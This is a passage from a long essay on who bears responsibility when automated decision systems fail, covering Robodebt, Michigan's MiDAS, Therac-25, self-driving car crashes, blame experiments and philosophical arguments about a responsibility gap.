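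The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedural rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record the committee's concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the proposal as rules to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions. One of those conditions concerns whether the information a person entered into a machine was accurate. Enforcing it might help a defendant whose colleague had typed in the wrong sum, but would not obviously help one whose software had counted a correctly entered sum four times.

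The next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include even this modest change, and left the part of the rules on hearsay, where it would go, as it was. Most of the amendments took effect on 5 October 2026. Nearly seven years after Fraser's judgment, the presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters still appears to be in force.

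### Robodebt

The Australian system that became known as Robodebt was easy to understand. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. If the person did not supply payslips, the department divided the total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

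Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She earns A$26,000 that year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$550. An apparent income of A$1,000 would reduce that by half of A$900, or A$450, to A$100. The department would conclude it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850 that she did not owe.

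The tax office's figure in this example is accurate. The error comes from the division, which gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight but can easily give the wrong one for anyone else. People who claim benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have had uneven earnings, so the department was using the method on the people it was least suited to.

Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, usually after other inquiries had failed. Robodebt greatly increased the number of cases and removed most of the human checking. It also made people disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips that were several years old and from employers that had closed. Deanna Amato, whose case settled whether the scheme was legal, received a demand for about A$2,700. When the department finally obtained her pay records, it calculated that she had been overpaid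 A$1.48.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 indicated that the law might have to change. But the proposal that then went to Cabinet, which forecast savings of more than A$1 billion, stated that no new legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

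A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on these events in July 2023. She called the scheme "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal. She found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the department had changed its mind about the need for legislation. Morrison rejected the findings against him and said that a minister was entitled to assume his officials had advised him properly.

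Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, accepted at the hearings that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet but said she had not noticed this at the time. Holmes thought that would be an extraordinary oversight for someone of Campbell's experience, and concluded that she had known and kept quiet because Morrison wanted the scheme and the savings depended on averaging.

Officials had several later chances to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the department could not establish a debt by averaging. An appeal would have produced a ruling from a higher authority, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, warned her superiors that the department was taking money people did not owe. In 2018 a law firm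 sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. That department paid the firm but left the opinion as a draft. Holmes found that officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, when he examined the scheme.

An official who has read a final opinion that a scheme is unlawful must either stop the scheme or explain why not. While the opinion remains a draft, the official can say that the legal position is still under consideration. These officials took some care to avoid finding out for certain whether the scheme was lawful, unlike Darley and Latané's students, who had no way to find out what the other listeners were doing.

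Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in 2019, gave the Royal Commission a clear version of the "following orders" defence. He had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts while privately doubting the figures, and said this was what a "dutiful cabinet minister" does. Holmes asked in reply whether such a minister misrepresents things to the public. The convention Robert relied on requires ministers to support the government's decisions, but not to give false statistics.

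In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped the practice that November and conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. He did not think the evidence then available showed that senior officials had known the scheme was illegal, and remarked that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Evidence from the Royal Commission later suggested that the officials' conduct was much less innocent than that. The claimants' lawyers took this evidence back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

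The consequences for individuals have been much smaller. In 2024 the Public Service Commission, which enforces the code of conduct for officials, found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code a total of 97 times. Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, were among them. Leon has pointed out that the scheme ended while she was in charge. Those still in the service kept their jobs but received sanctions such as reprimands and fines, while those who had left faced only publicity. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after an inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

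### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the program sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks, the same averaging method that Robodebt used. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job, she would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including those for which she had correctly reported no wages.

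MiDAS went further than Robodebt by also accusing claimants of fraud. A mismatch shows at most that the agency overpaid, but fraud requires intent to deceive. To establish intent, the program sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not reply within about ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. They then owed the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. The agency could take their wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when it did.

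The agency stopped making these fully automatic findings in 2015. It reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% did not involve fraud. A larger review in 2017 covered 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The agency reversed about 85% of the automatic findings and 44% of the others. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much human involvement helped. But 44% is very high for cases that an official had handled, and it suggests that many staff approved the program's conclusions without testing them.

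No single inquiry has traced who knew what in Michigan as Holmes did in Australia, so it is harder to say how far up the warnings went. The design was no secret inside the agency, however. Somebody chose to count silence as proof of intent, and a person could see the flaw in that without reading code. The agency also had a reason to be pleased with the results. It cut a large part of its staff around the time MiDAS arrived, and the fund that received its penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

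Claimants sued the agency and the people behind the system. The defendants in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS* included agency officials and three companies. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, SAS supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG helped oversee the project. The officials claimed the immunity that American law gives public employees unless they violate a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claims against several of them, because the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes one's property had been clear for decades. The ruling let the claims go forward without deciding whether any official had broken the law.

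In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts, the agency argued first that the claimants had sued too late and then that the state constitution gave them no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. The state settled for $20 million later that year, and the public paid the compensation, as in Australia.

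### Did anyone need to understand the system?

Weizenbaum expected responsibility to fail because large programs grow beyond what anyone who works with them can understand. Horizon is the case that best fits his explanation. It was a large system that engineers patched for years, and even Fujitsu did not always know why a branch's accounts did not balance. But the engineers did understand particular faults, sometimes very well, and recorded them in a log. A prosecutor needed only to learn that the log existed and read some of it to know that Horizon made mistakes, even without understanding the system.

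Robodebt does not fit Weizenbaum's warning about incomprehensible programs. Its rule was to divide annual income by 26, and a lawyer had explained to Australian officials what was wrong with that before they sent the first letters. They could not have pleaded that they didn't understand the system. MiDAS was more complicated, but its worst features were two simple rules, one about averages and one about unanswered questionnaires. Under Buchanan's remedy, each program would have printed its reasoning beside every decision. The Australian department would have carried on even with "annual income divided by 26" printed beside each debt.

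Much of what happened must therefore have a cause other than complexity, and the documents suggest that in each case somebody stood to lose by asking questions. A proper review of Horizon would have put past convictions in doubt. A final legal opinion on averaging would have cost the Australian government savings it had already announced, and careful checks in Michigan would have needed the staff the agency had just let go. The harm from not asking fell on sub-postmasters and claimants, who mostly complained one at a time. Horizon's helpline told many callers that nobody else was having their problem, which made it hard for them to discover the pattern.

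The clerks and auditors who acted on the outputs usually had no budget or reputation at stake, and automation bias probably describes their behaviour fairly. Many jurors and judges must have trusted Horizon for the same reason. Their deference was sincere and in some cases reasonable, given what others had withheld from them.

"Deferring to the system" is a much less accurate description of the people above them. Ismay advised against a review, but not because he had examined Horizon and believed it infallible. He told the Inquiry that he had set out only one side, and his report clearly explained what an honest answer might lead to. The officials who left a law firm's opinion in draft also understood it without difficulty. Complexity may have helped them afterwards, because an executive who says "I relied on the experts" is more believable when the subject is distributed accounting software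 than when it is long division. Australian ministers and officials made much the same claim, although the calculation in their case was long division.

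## Who gets the blame when an automated decision goes wrong?

The people who buy, build or run a system usually have an interest in who gets blamed for its errors, and those who most deserve the blame often avoid it. Courts blamed sub-postmasters for Horizon's errors years before an inquiry blamed anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu, even though the sub-postmasters had less control over the system than either organisation.

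Suppose the evicted claimant's story reaches the newspapers. The ministry could blame the clerk, who never opened the file. That would suit her manager, the minister and the vendor, because nobody would ask about the target, the purchase or the matching rule. The ministry could blame the vendor instead and perhaps get some of its money back, though the vendor would cite the warning in its manual. If the minister takes the blame, the clerk keeps her job and the vendor may keep its contract. Blaming the program suits nearly everyone except the claimant, since the ministry can promise to fix it and nobody has to resign.

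In 2017, after Lufthansa's main German competitor went bankrupt, passengers noticed that fares had risen sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which it said had responded to demand. The head of Germany's competition authority answered that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) set out to test whether companies can escape blame this way in practice, even if they ought not to.

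### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the best-known account of how blame shifts when automated systems fail, predicts that it will fall on a person. It compares the system's operator to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to absorb the force. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system's reputation, even if nobody planned it, by taking the blame for a system she had little control over.

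One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

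Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made errors, but so had the managers, who had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, and the designers, who had left the operators to guess at the most important fact about the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated described the problems as systemic, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. As Elish points out, "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error, not errors by designers or managers.

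Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

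French investigators listed several causes, including training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces the blame placed on pilots to regulations as well as to journalists. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and certification doesn't cover how well the pilot and autopilot work together. If an accident arises from the way they interact, the official conclusion is therefore that the autopilot worked and the pilot failed. Yet pilots who spend long hours watching a computer fly get less practice at flying by hand, and people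 are generally bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

Elish's evidence that the operators took the blame consists mostly of headlines, a television documentary and passages from official reports, which don't show how readers divided the blame. She also writes that the blame was misattributed, but whether it was depends on how much the operators deserved. By her own account, the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Her argument is more convincing as a claim that the operators took blame that others should have shared, which can be true even when an operator made a bad mistake.

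### Therac-25

Elish treats the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, as an exception. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

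The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a beam about a hundred times stronger, which passed through a target and a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient received a huge dose.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed the mistake and corrected it, and the screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready. She turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", together with a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause.

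The patient had in fact received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose, and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. The hospital's documents explained the message only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low.

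Her decision to carry on looks reckless only in hindsight. Operators saw malfunction messages constantly. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days, all for doses that were supposedly too low. One operator testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL had been telling hospitals the same thing. In June 1985 a patient in Georgia said the technician had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers said no. After an overdose in Ontario that July, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It warned American users to check the turntable by eye but did not mention that a patient had been hurt. It then modified the switch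 and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude.

That claim misled the staff of a hospital in Yakima, Washington, when a patient developed striped burns in December 1985. They considered whether her heating pad was the cause and X-rayed it to see if its wires matched the pattern. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. Leveson and Turner report that AECL gave much the same answer at Tyler and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none. The machine went back into service on 7 April, and four days later it fatally overdosed another patient there.

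The same operator was at the keyboard and remembered exactly what she had done. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the sequence until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only if someone corrected the entry quickly, as a practised typist would. Part of the program then kept the settings for the strong X-ray beam while another part moved the turntable to the electron position. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him how fast to type.

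The discovery cleared the operator, but it also gave everyone a simple explanation. A newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline, and most accounts of the accidents looked no further than the software error. Leveson and Turner call this focus misleading and dangerous, because correcting one error does not remove the conditions that made it lethal.

An older machine, the Therac-20, provides the best evidence for their view. It contained the same programming error, and it blew fuses when students at a Chicago radiation centre edited their entries in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL decided not to duplicate all these hardware protections in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at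 one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. AECL also had no proper procedure for following up reports of injuries.

Managers and engineers made these decisions, and none of them was a "bug". According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, AECL also mistook reliability for safety, because the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. In January 1987, nine months after the second Tyler accident, a Therac-25 at Yakima overdosed another patient. Investigators attributed that accident to a software error too.

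Elish offers several reasons why the operators escaped blame. The accidents came to light slowly, so reporters heard about them after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. The machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 the automation mostly worked as designed. She adds that the operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients in pain. But the Tyler operator did see a fault message, and a hostile lawyer could have said that she mistyped a prescription, ignored a warning and pressed "proceed". She was fortunate that a physicist in the building believed her and could make the machine fail in front of witnesses. The sub-postmasters lacked that protection because they could not reproduce Horizon's faults or read Fujitsu's log.

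### Tempe and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish reports that within days the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charging Vasquez. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez glancing down just before the impact.

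The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published preliminary findings two months later. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while the car was driving itself, and Elish cites a press report that this braking would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB's final report, issued in November 2019, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but listed other people's failings as contributing factors.

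| What the NTSB found | What followed in the criminal courts |
|---|---|
| Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and did too little about their tendency to relax | A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company |
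| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk and was impaired by drugs | None |
| Arizona did too little to oversee the testing of automated cars | None |

Vasquez is only partly a case of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her whole job and she could have done it. But Uber had withdrawn the second employee who used to ride along, leaving her alone to watch a car that nearly always drove itself. Human factors researchers had known for decades that people in such a job stop paying attention. Google had changed the direction of its own self-driving programme because it thought it could not reasonably solve this problem, so Uber had other options.

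The courts therefore punished a person who was at fault, and nobody else. This is partly because prosecutors find it much easier to prove that one person looked at a phone than that a company's poor safety culture amounted to a crime. But this also means that a company testing a dangerous system benefits from keeping an employee in the driving seat, because video can show her inattention but not the company's inadequate risk assessment.

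A civil jury can divide the blame among several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

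Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The victims' lawyers answered that the company had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Elon Musk had made both points in 2015, when he said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". The jury assigned about two-thirds of the blame to McGee and a third to Tesla.

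### What observers do in experiments

Accidents involve lawyers, publicity and grieving families, which makes it hard to tell why people blame one party more than another. Researchers have tried to isolate the causes by asking people to judge simpler cases.

For *"It's the Computer's Fault"*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about errors that computers had made. They found that 83% thought computers made decisions or had intentions, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible. The sample was small, and these students presumably knew better than most people that a program does what someone wrote. About a fifth of them still blamed the computer, which suggests that technical knowledge does not remove the temptation to do so.

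Feier and colleagues tested whether people can escape blame by handing a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide a third person's payment. The agent was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The third person could raise or cut the decision maker's pay by up to €4, and had to set the amount in advance for each possible outcome.

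| Outcome and available agent | Average reward if she used her own answers | Average reward if she delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Success, human agent | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success, machine agent | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Failure, human agent | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, machine agent | €0.85 | €1.30 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than people who had failed by themselves. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time. Delegating to a human made almost no difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

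That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but did not report a direct test of whether the gain from delegating to a machine was larger than the gain from delegating to a human. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not establish a difference between the two. People who delegated to a machine also received 32 cents more when it succeeded. That increase could be due to chance, but it is close in size to the increase after failure, so participants may have approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome. Even failures earned a small reward on average, rather than a punishment.

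Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied how people divide blame among an AI system, its developers and its users. Across three studies, the 1,153 participants put substantial blame on both developers and users. They blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair and users more when it seemed especially harmful. Neither perception had much effect on how much they blamed the machine, which depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Participants who thought it did blamed the machine about as much as they blamed the humans.

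Lima and colleagues also found that simple explanations of the system's decisions did not change how much people blamed anyone, unless the explanation revealed discrimination, for example by race or gender. People then put more blame on the developers and users, but not on the machine. So if programs showed their reasoning, as Buchanan proposed, and the clerk sent a false accusation anyway, the public would probably blame her and the programmers as much as before.

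These results cast doubt on the idea that blaming a machine necessarily relieves people of blame. Someone who is angry with the program can be just as angry with the ministry. Feier and colleagues measured only what happened to the person who delegated, not whether anyone blamed the algorithm.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the situation in Tempe. It described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public may therefore underreact to faults in automated cars. The paper's title fits Vasquez's case fairly well and suggests that a distracted driver can draw attention away from a real fault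 in the software.

Studies of professionals who take a machine's advice have found smaller effects. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged a doctor who followed an AI system's advice to give the standard treatment more favourably than one who rejected it. When the system advised an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave a doctor no similar protection. Following the machine therefore helped most when its advice matched standard practice, and participants may have been responding to that agreement.

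Following an algorithm's advice may not protect officials from blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy gave Americans accounts of judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Overall, participants did not blame judges significantly less for following the advice or significantly more for rejecting it, and advice from an algorithm had no greater effect than advice from other sources. If the Kentucky judges whom Albright studied were using recommendations to shield themselves from blame, they may have had less protection than they expected.

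### The operator or the machine?

Elish expects the person nearest an automated system to be blamed for the system's failures, while Feier and colleagues found signs that people can escape blame they deserve by delegating a task to a machine. The two studies concern people in different positions, so their findings conflict only if they are read as general claims about automation. Elish's operators worked alongside a machine that someone else had chosen. The participants in the German experiment chose the machine themselves and then took no further part in the task, which makes them more like the minister than the clerk. Both findings could therefore be true of the same organisation, where the minister is blamed less because she relied on a program, even though the clerk who worked beside it is blamed more.

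An operator seems more likely to become a scapegoat when she had a visible last chance to prevent the harm and when rules or job descriptions already call her responsible. The risk also seems to rise when the automation appears to have worked as designed, or the company holds the evidence that it did not, and when the press wants someone to blame quickly. All these conditions were present in Tempe, where a video of the driver came out two months before any official account of the software. According to the finding by Awad and colleagues, an operator who made a mistake is especially likely to be blamed, even if the machine's mistake was at least as serious.

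People are more likely to blame a machine when nobody stood between it and the victim, or when someone can show that it malfunctioned, as Hager did. Blame also depends on the audience, because only some people find it absurd to be angry with software. Blaming a programming error is particularly convenient for a company, which can correct the error and announce that the problem is over.

Who gets the blame also depends on the interests of whoever explains the failure. Lufthansa sold flights, so it lost little by blaming its booking system. AECL sold the Therac-25, and for as long as it could, it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A company whose main product is the machine has the strongest reason to blame the operator, while a public body that only uses the machine can more easily blame the computer.

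In the benefits office, the blame may therefore depend largely on who sends the letters. If the program sent them by itself, the ministry would probably apologise for a computer error and promise an update. But the letters carry the clerk's name, so the ministry can say that a member of staff reviewed the case.

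## Can it happen that no one is responsible?

Weizenbaum's remark that responsibility had evaporated suggests that a person can lose her home through a false accusation for which it would be wrong to blame anyone. That would be worse than the public blaming the clerk when it should blame the minister, because in that case somebody still deserves the blame. Some philosophers think a responsible person always exists but may be very hard to find. Others think machines that learn have caused harms for which nobody is responsible, and a few doubt that this would matter much.

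### Many hands

The difficulty also arises without computers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual responses distorted the idea of responsibility. One response holds the person at the top responsible for everything, so a minister is blamed for a letter she never heard of. Another holds the ministry responsible as a whole, so the claimant learns nothing about the part the clerk or the manager played. Thompson preferred to ask what each official caused and whether she acted freely, and then to examine her excuses. A clerk who says that a colleague would have sent the letter anyway is making an excuse about causation, while one who says that she had no choice is making an excuse about her will.

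Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and was at fault in doing so. She feared that computing would make both so hard to establish that nobody would step forward to answer for the harm, and she described four barriers:

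- *Many hands*: nobody makes all the decisions about a system, so it is unclear whose decision caused the harm.
- *Bugs*: developers call errors inevitable, so people treat careless work as a natural hazard.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the program and stop asking what anyone did.
- *Ownership without liability*: companies claim strong property rights over their software but deny liability for what it does, often in the licence terms.

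Nissenbaum later co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), an article on machine learning that found all four barriers had grown. One group may choose the data for a system, another may define the task, and others may train, test and monitor it. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and that model is also the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still thought it possible to trace a harm to its source, and called this "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

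Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. In 1,000 scans it will misread about 60. If a patient asks why it missed her tumour, the engineers can call her case a bug, which all software has. If she objects that there are sixty such cases, they can answer that the program is performing as promised. The researchers point out that someone who switches between these two answers can avoid accounting for any error. But people chose to accept 94% accuracy and decided whether a doctor should recheck the scans, and they can explain those decisions.

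Engineers can also blame chance. Developers often shuffle the examples on which they train a model, and changing the order can alter a tumour detector's performance by a surprising amount. But a developer who knows this can train the model several times and compare the results, so chance does not entirely excuse a bad result.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. On her view, the barriers to accountability hide the responsible people without making them any less responsible, and they come mostly from the way companies produce and sell software. Horizon and Robodebt support her view, because inquiries with the power to demand documents found people who had known about the faults, although this took years.

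Cooper and colleagues offer some evidence that the barriers can weaken. Computer scientists could have dismissed racial or sexual discrimination by algorithms as a bug or an inherent feature of machine learning, but many of them worked on ways to correct it. This shows that an excuse can stop being respectable within a profession, though not that anyone accepted the blame for the earlier discrimination.

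### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, thought that some machines leave no one responsible, rather than just hiding who is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he began with ordinary products. A machine's manual describes what it will do, which gives the operator control over it. Most people know how candles behave without a manual, so someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division stops working when a machine goes on learning after its sale, because then neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

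One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in a tall office building that learn from passengers' movements by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software must learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and it must change again when the conference ends. Matthias imagines that it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but can't promise that no passenger will ever be stranded. A machine that learns this way has to try things that may not work, so its mistakes are part of its design and nobody can remove them all in advance.

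Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a weapon that chooses its own targets and kills people in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and Sparrow thought that blaming them for choices they could not predict would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The more the weapon decides by itself, the less fair it seems to blame the officer who sent it out. No one can punish the weapon either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, who was writing about lifts and medical programs as well as missiles, thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

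Their arguments can be combined as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it, and she had enough control only if she could foresee it.
2. Some learning machines do harm that nobody who made, sold or used them could foresee.
3. A machine cannot itself be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for that harm.
5. It is a serious problem if nobody is responsible for such a harm.

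### Answering for the risk

An obvious reply is that whoever switched on an unpredictable machine knew it was unpredictable. This reply accepts premise 2 but denies premise 1, because it implies that a person can be responsible for a harm she did not specifically foresee. A builder who throws bricks off a roof without looking does not know whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame if he does.

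In a chapter about civilian deaths in war, Devitt (2022) uses Feinberg's account of fault, in which a person is reckless if she can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if she does not consider probable harm. Ignorance does not excuse a company that skips its tests to avoid learning the results, or a clerk who never opens the manual.

Matthias partly anticipated this reply in a footnote. He accepted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safer system to choose. The two points are closer than he suggested, because a person injured by a machine wants to know whether anyone wronged her, and selling her landlord a dangerous lift without a warning would be a wrong.

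The reply works only against people who took an unreasonable risk. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, knowing that it would wrongly diagnose some healthy people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The program raises the number of cases the local clinic finds from eight to 19, but 50 healthy people receive a frightening false diagnosis. If the clinic warned them that this could happen and arranged a second test, it seems wrong to blame anybody for their distress, much as it would be wrong to blame a careful surgeon for bad luck.

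Nobody is to blame in such a case, as Matthias says, but it is hard to see what anyone should have done instead. A more troubling gap would require a machine whose makers could not foresee even the general kind of harm it did. His examples don't quite provide one. In one, a robot dog discovers by itself that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer may not have predicted the gallop, but a firm that sells moving robots to families ought to have thought about collisions.

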